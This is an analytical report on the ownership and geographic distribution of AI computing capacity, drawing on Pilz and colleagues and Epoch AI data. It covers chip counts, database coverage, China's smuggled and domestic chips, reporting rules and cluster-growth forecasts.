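The dates are rough guesses, and plans of this size often change. The first phase of the Saudi project alone, with 18,000 GB300 chips, would equal about 45,500 H100s, slightly more than the four public machines above combined. But public money doesn't guarantee academic access. The dataset lists OpenAI as the user of Stargate UAE and the French AI company Mistral as the user of the Fluidstack campus.

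### Does it matter who owns the machines?

Pilz and colleagues argue that private ownership harms independent research. Academics have contributed to progress in AI and examined companies' systems from outside. Without large clusters, they have to work with smaller, less capable models, and their findings may not apply to the leading ones. The paper cites Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), who found that the academic share of large machine learning models fell from about 65 percent in 2012 to 10 percent in 2023.

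A counterargument, which Pilz and colleagues partly accept, is that access matters more than ownership. OpenAI, the clearest example, became one of the largest users of AI chips while owning almost none. Public ownership also didn't guarantee access for AI researchers in the past. In 2019 public institutions owned about 60 percent of the computing performance in the dataset, but few people used their machines for large AI training runs.

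This argument is right about ownership, but it doesn't solve the universities' problem, because OpenAI can raise billions of dollars to rent chips and a university can't. A government could help by paying for rented capacity or by building a machine. That choice depends mostly on cost and convenience, and it matters less than how much computing time researchers get.

How much computing capacity academics need depends on their research. At the efficiency assumed earlier for Colossus, training GPT-3 on Isambard-AI would take less than three and a half days. Academics with access to such a machine can therefore train models that only a few companies could train in 2020, but they still can't reproduce the training of today's leading models. Testing a finished model takes far less computing capacity than training it, but if a company keeps the model private, researchers also need the company's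 permission.

Pilz and colleagues also warn that governments are becoming less able to monitor AI development. Companies publish less about their research than public laboratories do, and governments often lack data on how much computing capacity their own countries have. Giving academics better access to computing would do little to change this. The paper suggests that governments could require companies to report the performance of their largest clusters and their total capacity. This would address the problem more directly than building public machines, and would also replace many of the estimates that outside researchers now depend on.

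## Which countries host the machines?

The United States hosts nearly three-quarters of the world's AI computing capacity, and China is second with roughly 10 to 15 percent. The TOP500 shows a much smaller American lead.

| Count | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| Machines on the TOP500, November 2026 | 163 (33%) | 18 (4%) |
| HPL speed of those machines (rough estimate) | about 40% | about 13% |
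| Performance of known AI clusters, March 2025 | about 75% | about 15% |
| AI computing capacity acquired since 2022, from customs records | 72% | about 10% |

### Machines and speed on the TOP500

The machine counts come from Xinhua's *Chinese supercomputer LineShine retains top spot in latest TOP500 ranking* (2026), which ranks China seventh by number of systems. China's count has been falling quickly. In June 2026 it had 30 systems, according to the Institute of Physics Belgrade. In November, 27 machines left the list to make room for newcomers, at least one of which, CTyun HPC, was Chinese. At least 13 of the 27 must therefore have been Chinese. Because China's operators submit so few machines, their old ones drop off the list and few new ones replace them.

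China's share of the list triples when it is measured by speed instead of number of machines. The ten fastest machines have about half of the list's 19.57 exaflop/s, so the other 490 average about 20 petaflop/s. Four of the top ten are American and total 4.7 exaflop/s. If the other 159 American machines match that 20 petaflop/s average, the United States has about 7.9 exaflop/s, or 40 percent. The same calculation gives China 2.5 exaflop/s, or 13 percent, but only about 2 percent without the LineShine machine.

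### AI clusters and chips

In the dataset of Pilz and colleagues, the United States had about 70 percent of AI cluster performance at the start of 2019 and China had about 20 percent. China's share rose to about 40 percent by early 2022, then fell to 15 percent by March 2025. Pilz and colleagues are unsure whether the peak was real, because their dataset covers only a small part of the world's clusters. Sunway OceanLight, which they hesitated to count as an AI supercomputer, could have caused much of the peak, since it made up nearly a third of the Chinese performance in the dataset at the end of 2021.

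The paper's absolute totals are less consistent than its percentages.

| | 16-bit FLOP/s | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 9.1 × 10²⁰ | 850,000 |
| China | 1.9 × 10²⁰ | 110,000 |
| European Union | 5.6 × 10¹⁹ | 50,000 |
| US lead over China | 4.8 times | 7.7 times |

According to the paper's text, the American total is almost nine times China's, a ratio that fits neither column. Only the first column matches the shares of 75 and 15 percent. Numerical precision probably explains most of the difference between the columns. Dividing China's 16-bit speed by the H100's 8-bit speed gives 96,000, close to the 110,000 in the table. Most of the Chinese clusters therefore apparently have no recorded 8-bit speed and count for half as much as they would at 16 bits.

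Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* makes a later, separate estimate from customs records and data on domestic chip production. It puts 72 percent of the AI computing capacity acquired since 2022 in the United States and about 10 percent in China, including the chips China makes itself. The two methods closely agree on the American share, which is good evidence for it because one relies on announcements of clusters and the other on trade. The lower Chinese figure doesn't prove that China's share has fallen since March 2025, because the cluster dataset includes older machines and many government ones, while the customs estimate starts in 2022.

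### Europe, Japan and the Gulf states

Europe and Japan look far stronger on the TOP500 than in the AI data. In June 2026 Europe had about 154 machines on the list, almost as many as the United States with 162. Japan had 44 and Germany 41. Europe had a little over a quarter of the list's total speed, by the same rough method as above. But the European Union had only about 5 percent of the AI cluster performance in March 2025, and Epoch AI describes the roles of Germany, Japan and France as marginal.

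The two counts measure different kinds of investment. European and Japanese governments pay for scientific machines and submit them to the TOP500. Two more EuroHPC systems, DAEDALUS in Greece and Arrhenius in Sweden, entered the top 50 in June. Technology companies, largely American, own most of the AI clusters. Pilz and colleagues trace this to an earlier lead in cloud computing, where Amazon, Microsoft and Google had 68 percent of the world market in 2019.

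The Gulf states' rank depends almost entirely on whether a count includes planned machines. TRG Datacenters' *The World's Top AI Superpowers in 2025* puts the United Arab Emirates second in the world with 23.1 million H100-equivalents and China seventh with 400,000. The UAE figure must include planned clusters as well as existing ones, since chip makers had sold only about 20 million H100-equivalents worldwide by the end of 2025.

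Including planned projects also distorts the comparison with China, because outsiders know little about Chinese projects. US Federal Reserve staff (2026) left China out of their chart of planned clusters for this reason, and they treat Epoch AI's figures for China's existing clusters as lower bounds. The chips on their way to the Gulf were far fewer than TRG's ranking implies. McGuire reports in *China's AI Chip Deficit* that the United States planned to sell the Emirates 35,000 GB300 chips in 2025. These are equivalent to about 89,000 H100s, or twice as many if the figure refers to two-GPU superchips.

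### China's anonymous entries

Most of the public data on Chinese AI clusters is anonymized. In its cluster dataset, Epoch AI conceals the names of Chinese systems and rounds their numbers to one significant figure. It also removes the links to sources and keeps the originals private, though it may give some trusted researchers access.

Epoch AI took this step to keep its sources available, after reports that coverage by American think tanks had made Chinese organizations less open. Pilz and colleagues add that some Chinese websites cited in public reports were later redacted or replaced with malware. They also withhold their methods for finding Chinese machines. The concern seems reasonable, since a dataset built from public web pages can't be updated or rechecked once the pages disappear.

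Anonymizing Chinese systems prevents outsiders from checking the Chinese total. In a copy of the data on a third-party site, *Power & grid demand*, two consecutive rows both read "Anonymized Chinese System" and list a size of 10,000 H100-equivalents, with no chip type or power. They could be two clusters or one cluster entered twice. Because sizes are rounded to one significant figure, 10,000 can stand for anything from 9,500 to just under 15,000, so the two rows together could represent as few as 9,500 H100-equivalents or nearly 30,000.

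Rounding errors partly cancel when there are many entries, so they probably have little effect on China's 15 percent share. Missing cluster names are a bigger problem because, without them, nobody outside Epoch AI can compare a cluster with satellite images, follow its upgrades or point out that it has closed.

Official Chinese statistics don't supply the missing data. Inner Mongolia, a region in northern China with many new data centers, had 363,000 petaflop/s of computing capacity in August 2026, nearly four times as much as two years earlier, according to People's Daily's *Inside China's "unlikely" AI computing hub* (2026). The article doesn't give the numerical precision. The figure would equal about 367,000 H100s if it was measured at 16-bit precision, but only 183,000 at 8-bit.

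### Huawei's site at Horinger

Epoch AI's newer work on data center sites is easier to check because it names the sites and publishes the evidence. Its most detailed Chinese case is a Huawei campus at Horinger in Inner Mongolia. Cottier and Bye (2026), in *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap*, estimate that the campus has 81,000 H100-equivalents. That is about 7 percent of the capacity of Colossus 2, the largest American site.

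The campus has three zones with nearly identical three-story buildings. Those in the north zone have few cooling towers, so they are unlikely to contain powerful AI chips, and Cottier and Bye leave them out. Four buildings in the other zones have dense cooling equipment. The estimate then proceeds roughly as follows, using figures from the study and from Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger*:

- The cooling equipment on the four buildings could support 286 MW of IT power.
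- About 76 percent of the server racks in the surrounding development zone are reportedly occupied, which reduces this to about 216 MW.
- One building was not yet running. Without it, the site has 170 MW.
- Huawei's sales figures, with four months allowed for installation, suggest that the three working buildings contain about 105,000 Ascend 910C chips and 8,000 of the older 910B.
- A 910C has about 0.76 times the peak speed of an H100, and a 910B has less. Together the chips equal about 81,000 H100s.

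The researchers used images to judge whether each building was in use. One image showed water vapor above a cooling tower. In others, the fans had colored "ghosts", which appear when a fan moves while the satellite is recording the image. Based on these signs, the first building was running in June 2025, the second by May 2026 and the third by August. The site's capacity rose from 19,000 H100-equivalents to 41,000 and then 81,000. Epoch AI expects 104,000 when the fourth building opens, probably in December, and 141,000 in early 2028.

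The 90 percent confidence interval for the current figure runs from 36,000 to 141,000. Nobody outside has seen the chips, so their type is inferred from what Huawei was selling at the time. The occupancy rate is an average for the whole development zone and may not fit these buildings. Cottier and Bye checked the result against Huawei's total sales and found that Horinger would have used about 11 percent of all the 910C chips available by August, which they consider plausible for a flagship site.

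Even so, Horinger is clearly far smaller than Colossus 2. At the top of the interval, it would have 13 percent of Cottier and Bye's figure for Colossus 2, which is 1.1 million H100-equivalents. Epoch AI's more recent estimate of 1.5 million lowers the central figure from 7 percent to about 5. The gap in useful work may be even larger because, according to McGuire, the Chinese AI developer DeepSeek found that the 910C performs only 60 percent as well as an H100.

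It is less certain that Horinger is typical of the largest Chinese sites. Cottier and Bye searched broadly and found only two others likely to match or slightly exceed it: VNET's site in Ulanqab, also in Inner Mongolia, and another Huawei campus in Wuhu. Larger ones may follow. DeepSeek plans to install at least 160,000 Ascend 950DT chips at a site it is building in Inner Mongolia, according to a Bloomberg report relayed by TechNode (2026). Each chip is about half as fast as an H100, so 160,000 would equal about 80,000 H100s, almost exactly Horinger's present size.

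Comparing the largest sites also exaggerates the gap between the United States and China, because China's capacity is spread over many smaller sites. China's largest sites have 5 to 7 percent of the capacity of America's largest, but by the customs estimate, China as a whole has about 14 percent of US capacity.

### Smuggled, domestic and rented chips

China's total also depends on which chips a count includes. Since 2022 the United States has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China, and Chinese companies have responded by smuggling chips, buying Chinese ones and renting capacity abroad. The table shows approximate totals for the end of 2025. It starts from the share of just over 5 percent that Epoch AI estimated before counting smuggled chips.

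| Chips counted | Million H100-equivalents | Share of the 20 million sold worldwide |
|---|---|---|
| Bought legally or made by Huawei | 1.1 | 5–6% |
| The same, plus smuggled chips (median estimate) | 1.8 | 9% |
| The same, plus smuggled chips (low to high estimate) | 1.4 to 2.7 | 7–14% |
| Median with smuggled chips, plus the low estimate of rented capacity | 2.4 | 12% |

Epoch AI estimates that smugglers brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into China through 2025, with a median of 660,000. The evidence comes mainly from indictments and press reports, so Epoch AI has to allow for an unknown number of undetected cases. The Washington think tank CNAS (2025) estimated a median of about 140,000 chips for 2024 alone, with a range of 10,000 to several hundred thousand. In April 2026 Epoch AI added smuggled chips to its estimate of what China owns. This raises China's share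 by more than half and must lower at least one other country's total, because the world total already included the chips as Nvidia sales.

Trade statistics partly support the smuggling estimates. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. Even if the whole $3.2 billion difference were chips, it would amount to only about 107,000 H100s at $30,000 each, a sixth of the median estimate. If the median is right, most of the smuggled chips took other routes or don't show up in these statistics.

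Chips from Chinese designers belong in China's total wherever their parts were made, but counting them makes China look more self-sufficient than it is. Epoch AI reported that Huawei had overtaken Nvidia as China's main source of AI computing capacity, at least in rated speed. Huawei's best chip of 2025 contained processor parts made in Taiwan and memory from South Korea. For 2026, Epoch AI expects Huawei to produce 1.5 million chips, equivalent to 880,000 H100s and less than 4 percent of Nvidia's output. About a third of those chips would use foreign memory that Huawei had stockpiled or smuggled, and China could not yet replace that third by itself.

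Computing capacity that Chinese companies rent abroad counts toward another country's total. American export rules generally let Chinese companies rent advanced chips through the cloud but not own them. How much they rent is almost unknown. *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* gives a range from 670,000 to 9 million H100-equivalents. The upper figure isn't plausible because, after leading American AI developers had taken their share, the American cloud companies would have almost nothing left for their own products and other customers. But even the lower figure is about as large as the median estimate for smuggled capacity.

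*How Much Compute Does China Have?*, from ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology and policy, adds up legal shipments, smuggled chips, domestic production and Western cloud access, and arrives at about 2.7 million H100-equivalents. A companion article estimates the computing capacity that China's AI workloads require and gets 2.8 million. This is only weak confirmation, because the companion article's author already knew the first result and admits to a good deal of guessing.

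The host country can be a poor guide to who owns, uses or controls the chips. ByteDance's plan to use 36,000 B200 chips in Malaysia, described earlier, would add about 91,000 H100-equivalents to Malaysia's total, more than Epoch AI's central estimate for the whole Horinger site. Neither the chips' owner nor their user would be Malaysian, and US export rules would determine whether Nvidia could supply them.

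## How much do the databases miss, and which findings survive?

Epoch AI's GPU Clusters dataset covered 10 to 20 percent of the world's AI computing capacity in early 2025, and Epoch's newer database of data center sites covered an estimated 46 percent in December 2026. The cluster dataset covers companies unevenly, with nearly half of one large company's chips and none of another's, so its proportions may be wrong and each finding has to be tested separately. The data are good enough to show that companies have more capacity than governments, that the United States has more than China, and that capacity is growing rapidly, but not to rank individual companies, chip types or smaller countries.

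### How researchers estimate coverage

Coverage is the capacity in a database divided by the real total. Nobody knows the real total, so Pilz and colleagues compared their dataset with four outside estimates: chip production, the chips that large companies reportedly own, a market research firm's total for China, and the largest known training runs.

The table gives the comparison with chip production up to the end of 2024.

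| Chip | Estimated production | In the dataset | Stated coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H100 and H200 | 2.5–4.5 million | 830,000 | 20–37% |
| Nvidia A100 | 1.5–3 million | 234,000 | 8–16% |
| AMD MI300 | 400,000 | 72,000 | 18% |
| Google TPU | over 4 million | 95,000 | under 4% |
| Nvidia chips for China (H20, H800, A800) | over 1.2 million | 2,000 | about 2% |
| All types | 9.6–13.1 million | 1.2 million | 9–13% |

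Two of these percentages don't match the counts beside them. The 830,000 H100s and H200s would be 18 to 33 percent of production, and the 2,000 Chinese versions would be less than 0.2 percent. The stated 2 percent is closer if it includes 30,000 H20s that DeepSeek probably owns. The researchers left those out of the analysis because they weren't sure the chips were all in one place.

The production estimates are also rough. The high figure for the H100 is based on average shipments of a million per quarter in 2024. That now looks too high, because Nvidia later said it had shipped only 4 million Hopper chips outside China by October 2025. Coverage of the H100 was therefore at least 21 percent. The TPU figure is weaker still, because it is based on an outside estimate of 2 million for 2023 and an assumption that the number was the same in 2024.

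Coverage by company varies even more.

| Company | Nvidia chips reportedly owned or bought by end of 2024 | In the dataset | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta | 350,000 | 149,000 | 43% |
| CoreWeave | 175,000 | 57,000 | 33% |
| Microsoft | 475,000–855,000 | 118,000 | 14–25% |
| Google | 170,000 | 8,000 | 5% |
| ByteDance | 310,000 | 8,000 | 3% |
| Amazon | 200,000 | 0 | 0% |
| Apple | 180,000 | 0 | 0% |
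| Tencent | 230,000 | 0 | 0% |
| All eight | 2.1–2.5 million | 340,000 | 14–16% |

The paper gives 23 percent for CoreWeave, apparently using the company's 250,000 GPUs of all kinds as the denominator. Its text gives 10 percent for Amazon, not zero. The difference is probably a 20,000-chip cluster that Amazon announced in 2023 without saying whether it was on one campus. Pilz and colleagues warn that nobody can verify the reported totals. Apple's, for example, comes from an estimate of 22,500 servers with eight chips each. Microsoft's range is 19 percent of estimated H100 production, so it isn't an independent check on the production figures.

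For China, the researchers used a total from IDC. By that measure, the dataset held 10 to 20 percent of the country's 16-bit capacity at the end of every year from 2020 to 2024. This share is higher than the near-zero figures for ByteDance, Tencent and Nvidia's Chinese chips because many Chinese entries record a speed but no chip type. Those entries count toward the national total but not toward any count of chips.

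The last comparison uses the 25 largest AI training runs known in March 2025. For 12 of them, the dataset includes a machine that the developer plausibly used. In three of the 12 cases, nobody has confirmed that the developer used that machine. In another three, the researchers learned of the machine only from reports about the training run, so its presence in the dataset is weak evidence of coverage. Six runs have neither problem, and three of those are Meta's. The dataset has no machine for any of Anthropic's three models on the list.

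Later sales data support the overall coverage estimate of 10 to 20 percent. The clusters in the dataset add up to roughly 1.1 million H100-equivalents. The world had about 5.3 million in operation at the end of 2024, by the calculation given earlier. At threefold growth a year, that would have been 6.4 million by March 2025, so the dataset would cover about 17 percent. This is higher than the 9 to 13 percent in the table of chips because that table counts an old TPU the same as an H100, and the dataset's coverage is best for the H100.

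### Coverage of the site database

Epoch AI put the coverage of its AI Data Centers hub at 44 percent in September 2026, when it had 86 sites. The December estimate has such a wide interval (30 to 79 percent) that a two-point rise is not by itself evidence that coverage grew. But coverage has grown since the hub's launch, when its first 13 sites had about 2.5 million H100-equivalents, around a sixth of the world's working capacity.

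A rough calculation gives a similar result. The five largest sites average about 1,100 H100-equivalents per megawatt of IT power. Smaller and older sites probably average less, so 1,000 is a reasonable guess for the whole hub. Its 15.7 gigawatts would then power about 16 million H100-equivalents. If the 40 million sold by the end of September are all running by the end of the year, the hub covers about 40 percent of them.

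The hub has far fewer entries than the cluster dataset but much higher coverage, because so much capacity is at a few sites. Its five largest sites together have 4.9 million H100-equivalents, or about 12 percent of the world total. Individual entries are less stable than the total. Meta's Prometheus dropped out of Epoch AI's top five in late November but has since returned to fourth place, now listed at 770,000 H100-equivalents.

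### Why uneven coverage matters more

A database that contains 12 percent of both company and public machines misses most of them but still gives the correct ratio between the two sectors. If it contains 12 percent of one and 50 percent of the other, the ratio is off by a factor of about four.

The company table shows how this can reverse a ranking. The dataset includes more Nvidia chips for Meta than for Microsoft, although Microsoft reportedly owned between 1.4 and 2.4 times as many as Meta. Coverage also differs by chip type. The dataset has almost nine H100s and H200s for every TPU, while the production estimates suggest about one for every TPU. Pilz and colleagues therefore avoid analyzing individual companies and chip types.

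Dividing each group's recorded capacity by its coverage gives an estimate of its total capacity, and comparing these totals gives corrected shares. The table does this for the split between companies and the public sector, leaving out mixed ownership for simplicity. The coverage figures are assumptions: 12 percent for companies, which is near the low end of the estimates above, and 50 percent for governments and universities, which publish much more.

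| | Recorded share | Assumed coverage | Share ÷ coverage | True share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Private, 2025 | 80% | 12% | 6.67 | 94% |
| Public, 2025 | 20% | 50% | 0.40 | 6% |
| Private, 2019 | 40% | 12% | 3.33 | 74% |
| Public, 2019 | 60% | 50% | 1.20 | 26% |

With these assumptions, companies had about 94 percent of capacity in 2025, rather than 80. For their true share to be only 50 percent, the error would have to be in the opposite direction, with the dataset covering four times as large a share of company capacity as of public capacity. Coverage averages about 15 percent for the eight companies above, so public coverage would have to be below 4 percent. That is hard to believe, because the dataset draws on every TOP500 list since 2014. The chip ownership data also show companies far ahead.

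The dataset shows the public sector ahead in 2019, but this result is less reliable. Google was already using its own chips that year and seldom announced its clusters. If coverage was as uneven then as the table assumes, companies already had about three-quarters of the capacity, and they later extended a large lead rather than overtaking the public sector. Companies' growth relative to the public sector is more certain, because the ratio between the two rises sixfold with or without the correction. The findings that companies dominate now and have gained on the public sector therefore survive, but the claim that governments and universities were ahead in 2019 may hold only for the very largest machines.

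The split between public and private capacity depends less on definitions than on coverage. Epoch AI's *FAQ* says that "sovereign AI" projects made up about 15 percent of Nvidia's AI sales in 2025, but that companies seem to own most of them. Counting them all as public would move roughly a tenth of that year's new capacity from the private to the public sector.

### Country shares

The same test works for the United States and China, whose recorded shares are 75 and 15 percent. The two countries could be equal only if the dataset covered American machines five times as well as Chinese ones. It covered about 20 percent of Chinese capacity at the end of 2024, so it would have to cover all American capacity, but it is missing nearly everything owned by Google, Amazon and Apple.

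The customs estimate described earlier puts the United States at 72 percent and China at about 10 percent. If that is right, the cluster dataset covers China about 1.4 times as well as the United States and slightly understates the American lead. The comparison is rough because the two counts start in different years.

Pilz and colleagues point out that a single cluster can also distort a small sample. Colossus has 16 percent of all the performance in their dataset. If they had missed it, the American share would have been 70 percent instead of 75, and the private share 76 percent instead of 80. Both would still be large majorities. But the European Union's recorded total is only about 56,000 H100s at 16-bit precision, so adding one missed cluster of 50,000 would nearly double it. The order of the countries below China is therefore uncertain.

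The site database covers much more of the world's capacity but is a worse guide to China's share. Globaia's *The Build-out*, a website that maps the database, notes that only three of the 86 sites in September were Chinese, and attributes this to the limits of what open sources can verify. If each of the three were as large as Huawei's campus at Horinger, together they would hold about 243,000 H100-equivalents. If China had 10 percent of the world's working capacity, it would have around 3 million. The database would then cover about 8 percent of China's capacity, compared with 44 percent of the world's, and calculating shares directly from it would give China less than 2 percent.

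### Growth rates

Low coverage doesn't bias a growth rate if it stays the same over time. If coverage changes, the error is spread over the years in the period, so it distorts short trends more than long ones. Suppose the largest clusters known in 2019 really were the largest, but by March 2025 the true leaders were twice as fast as the known ones. Leading clusters would then have grown 2.8 times a year instead of 2.5. With the same twofold error over the 21 months of single-site records, the true rate would be 4.9 instead of 3.3 if the researchers had missed the larger sites at the end, or 2.2 if they had missed them at the start.

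The cluster trend can be checked against estimates, published by developers and independent researchers, of how much arithmetic went into training the largest AI models. Pilz and colleagues calculated the peak speed each training run required by dividing its total arithmetic by its length and assuming that the machine reached 40 percent of its peak speed. This requirement grew by a factor of 3.4 a year, while the speed of the leading company clusters grew by a factor of 3.0. The leading clusters were consistently about ten times as fast as the largest training runs required.

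If researchers had been missing more and more of the largest clusters, the requirement would have grown faster than the known machines. It grew slightly faster, but a gap of that size could easily be chance (p = 0.18). But the check is too weak to rule out the error assumed above. Over six years, the difference between 3.4 and 3.0 compounds to a factor of two.

Epoch AI believes the data in *Largest AI Data Center* include most of the record-holding sites since 2024. That seems plausible for sites this large, but it is a judgment rather than a measurement. Missing sites don't affect the estimated growth of the world total, which is based on chip sales.

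People often mistake growth in a database for growth in actual computing capacity. The hub's recorded capacity rose roughly sixfold in its first year, mostly because Epoch AI added sites that already existed. A valid comparison over time requires each site's history, which the hub also provides.

### Other errors

Recorded start dates are usually somewhat late, but they can also be too early if an owner announces a cluster before anyone can use it. At 2.5-fold growth a year, an error of three months makes a cluster look about 26 percent too large or too small for its date. That can determine whether the cluster appears to have set a record, but it hardly affects the long-term trend. Even if the average delay had grown by three months between 2019 and 2025, the measured annual growth would fall only from 2.5-fold to 2.4-fold.

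Double counting is mainly a risk for people who reuse the data. Epoch AI offers its cluster dataset in two files and recommends the one with the paper's filters already applied. Totals by owner and by user also overlap. Anthropic rents TPUs from Google, so adding Anthropic's capacity to Google's counts the rented chips twice.

Counting announced but unbuilt capacity can cause much larger errors. Companies often publish the final size of a project without saying when each part will open. Epoch AI estimated in November 2025 that Meta's Hyperion and Microsoft's Fairwater would each have the equivalent of 5 million H100s when complete, more than three times the size of Colossus 2 today. It expected the first part of Hyperion to open only in January 2028. A ranking by announced size could put a site with no working chips in first place. Plans can also stall, as when construction of the second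 phase at Fairwater in Wisconsin paused in January 2025. Globaia sensibly keeps forecasts out of the current values in its charts. It draws a straight line between dated estimates but never across the present day, so the current value is always the last verified one.

Retired chips are still a minor problem. Epoch AI thinks AI chips typically last three to six years, but those sold in 2022 and 2023 make up only about 4 percent of all capacity sold by September 2026. The cluster dataset's filters apparently don't remove retired machines, but Summit, for example, would account for only about 0.3 percent of the total.

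The gap between peak speed and useful work would not affect shares or growth rates if every machine reached the same percentage of its peak. But Chinese chips seem to fall further below their rated speed than American ones, so comparing peak speeds probably makes the American lead look too small.

The lag between sales and installation can be longer than it looks, because Nvidia and other chip companies record revenue when they deliver to their immediate customer, which may be a firm that assembles servers. Sales totals also leave out the chip companies' unsold stock. These delays shift the timing of the world total but affect its growth rate much less.

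Epoch AI notes that one chip owner can be clearly ahead of another even when their published intervals overlap. The estimates for two companies that buy from Nvidia both depend on how many chips Nvidia sold, so an error in that total shifts both estimates in the same direction.

The hardest problem may be deciding what counts as one machine. The choice affects records for the largest machine but not totals by country or sector. If training across several campuses becomes normal, the size of the largest campus will be a weaker indicator of who can train the largest model, and Pilz and colleagues expect attention to move to each company's total capacity.

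### Would compulsory reporting help?

Most of these gaps exist because owners can keep their machines secret. In October 2023, the United States began to require the kind of reports that Pilz and colleagues suggest. President Biden's Executive Order 14110 directed the Commerce Department to collect reports on any computing cluster with a theoretical peak of at least 10²⁰ operations per second.

In September 2024 the department's Bureau of Industry and Security published a proposal to make the reports a regular duty, *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024). Its legal basis was the executive order and the Defense Production Act, a law on industry and national security, according to Steptoe's *BIS Proposes New Reporting Requirements for Advanced AI Models and Computing Clusters*. According to Akin Gump's *BIS Proposes Reporting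 Requirements for Large AI Models and Computing Clusters*, owners would report every quarter on clusters above the threshold whose internal network ran at 300 gigabits per second or faster, and on their plans for the next six months. Developers of very large AI models would also have to report.

The proposal had not become a final rule when President Trump revoked the order on January 20, 2025. The Defense Production Act remained in force, but the revocation ended the instruction to use it for this purpose.

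The rule would have covered very few machines at first. A threshold of 10²⁰ operations per second equals about 50,500 H100s at 8-bit precision, or 101,000 at 16-bit. In June 2024 the largest AI cluster in the dataset, one of Meta's, had 24,576. Colossus, with 100,000, had been running for about a week when the bureau published its proposal. Because the threshold was fixed, the rule would have covered more machines every year. Today about 20,000 B300s would reach it, and they need less than 50 megawatts of IT power. The sites in Epoch AI's hub average 159 megawatts. Many of them would qualify, unless their owners divided the chips among separate networks.

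Even so, the rule would have added little to public databases. The reports would have gone to the government, and the duty to report applied to "covered U.S. persons", so Chinese companies' clusters in China would have gone unreported.

The European Union has a reporting rule in force, but its purpose is energy efficiency. The Energy Efficiency Directive of 2023 requires data centers with more than 500 kilowatts of power demand to report, as the European Commission explains. By Epoch AI's power figures, 500 kilowatts is enough for only about 340 H100s. Operators had to send their first reports by September 15, 2024, and later ones by May 15 each year, according to EUDCA's *Energy Efficiency Directive*, a guide from the data center industry's European association. Inside Energy & Environment's *New Sustainability Reporting Requirements for Data Centers in the EU* (2024) lists the required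 contents, which include the data center's name, owner, operator, location and number of racks.

This is close to a register of European data centers, but outsiders can't read it. The Commission publishes only aggregated figures, on an online dashboard and in a July 2025 analysis of the first year's reports. According to the regulation, the data are meant to help assess energy efficiency, renewable power, waste heat, cooling and water use, none of which shows how many AI chips a site has. Even a perfect European register would add little to global coverage, because the European Union has only about 5 percent of recorded AI cluster performance.

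The European Commission's draft *Establishment of a common Union rating scheme for data centres* (March 2026) would add a public rating. Operators would need to produce energy labels from August 2027, according to the law firm Philip Lee. The draft doesn't address the efficiency of the computers themselves, an omission that Uptime Intelligence's *Draft EED delegated regulation sidesteps critical issues* (2026) criticizes. The label would therefore do little to improve estimates of computing capacity.

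Omaar (2024), in *Comments to the Bureau of Industry and Security on Proposed Rule*, objected to the use of computing thresholds in the American proposal for compulsory reporting. A threshold is a crude test of danger, since a cluster's speed doesn't reveal what its owner does with it, but that matters less if the aim is only to count capacity. In Europe, the trade association DIGITALEUROPE is more worried about the regulation that could follow reporting. Its *Position paper on rating and reporting scheme for data centres* (2026) calls performance standards premature and potentially harmful, and asks for changes to the reporting rules. Companies have a reason to resist even a simple questionnaire if they expect it to lead to limits.

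The cost of reporting is a weak objection for the largest clusters. At $25,000 per chip, 50,500 H100s cost about $1.3 billion, and their owner must already know how many it has and how much power they use. The objection is stronger for the European threshold, which covers fairly small operators and involves reporting many indicators.

Secrecy is a more serious concern, because a detailed public list of sites could help attackers as well as competitors. But researchers don't need the names of individual sites to estimate coverage. A government could publish its country's total capacity by sector, and researchers could compare their databases with it. The European dashboard already takes this approach to energy. The approach works less well in a small country, where a total may reveal the size of the only large site.

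Governments could also collect the data from chip designers instead of cluster owners. Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024) argue in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* that computing hardware is easier to govern than data or algorithms because it is physical and comes from an extremely concentrated supply chain. A handful of designers sell nearly all AI chips. Reports of their sales by customer and destination could replace the price estimates behind the world total and break down the large "Other" category of owners. These reports wouldn't show which chips had been installed, or where smuggled ones ended up.

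## Can the counts be used to forecast AI compute?

Pilz and colleagues extended their growth trends to June 2030. If the trends hold, the leading AI cluster will then have 2 million chips, cost $200 billion in hardware and need 9 gigawatts of power. Its 16-bit speed would be 2 × 10²² FLOP/s, equal to about 20 million H100s. The forecast is yearly, and the date of its first projection, June 2026, has already passed.

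### The June 2026 step

The forecast starts from Colossus in March 2025 and multiplies each quantity by its yearly growth factor. The June 2026 values match one year of growth. For example, 200,000 chips × 1.6 is 320,000, which the paper rounds to 300,000, and 300 MW × 2 is 600 MW. But March 2025 and June 2026 are fifteen months apart, so the paper seems to have left out three months of growth. Including those months would have raised the June 2026 forecast from 500,000 H100-equivalents to about 630,000.

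By Epoch AI's later figures, the largest site in mid-June 2026 was Colossus 2.

| | Forecast for June 2026 | Colossus 2, mid-June 2026 | Forecast for June 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16-bit speed (FLOP/s) | 5 × 10²⁰ | 1.1 × 10²¹ | 1 × 10²¹ |
| H100-equivalents | 500,000 | 1,112,000 | 1 million |
| AI chips | 300,000 | 440,000 | 500,000 |
| Facility power | 600 MW | 1,100–1,400 MW | 1,000 MW |
| Hardware cost | $14 billion | over $19 billion | $25 billion |

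The power range assumes that a facility needs 20 to 50 percent more power than its IT equipment uses, as Epoch AI estimates. The cost covers only the chips, at the earlier figure of $43,000 each, so it is a minimum. Colossus 2 reached the speed and power forecast for June 2027 a year early.

The paper's table uses 16-bit speeds and Epoch AI uses 8-bit speeds, but the choice makes little difference when comparing H100s with Blackwell chips.

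The choice of site and date matters more. On June 11, Epoch AI still ranked Meta's Prometheus first, with 760,000 H100-equivalents, and expected Colossus 2 to reach 1.1 million on July 1. A check that week would have found the forecast too low by a factor of 1.5 rather than 2.2. The cooling equipment visible at Colossus 2 in June would have supported about 914,000 H100-equivalents, which gives a factor of 1.8. Defining a system as a single cluster could remove almost all of the error. If each phase of Colossus 2 had its own network, the largest cluster would be the latest expansion, with 220,000 chips, or 556,000 H100-equivalents. But the paper counts all phases on a campus together, so the forecast was too low by the paper's own definition.

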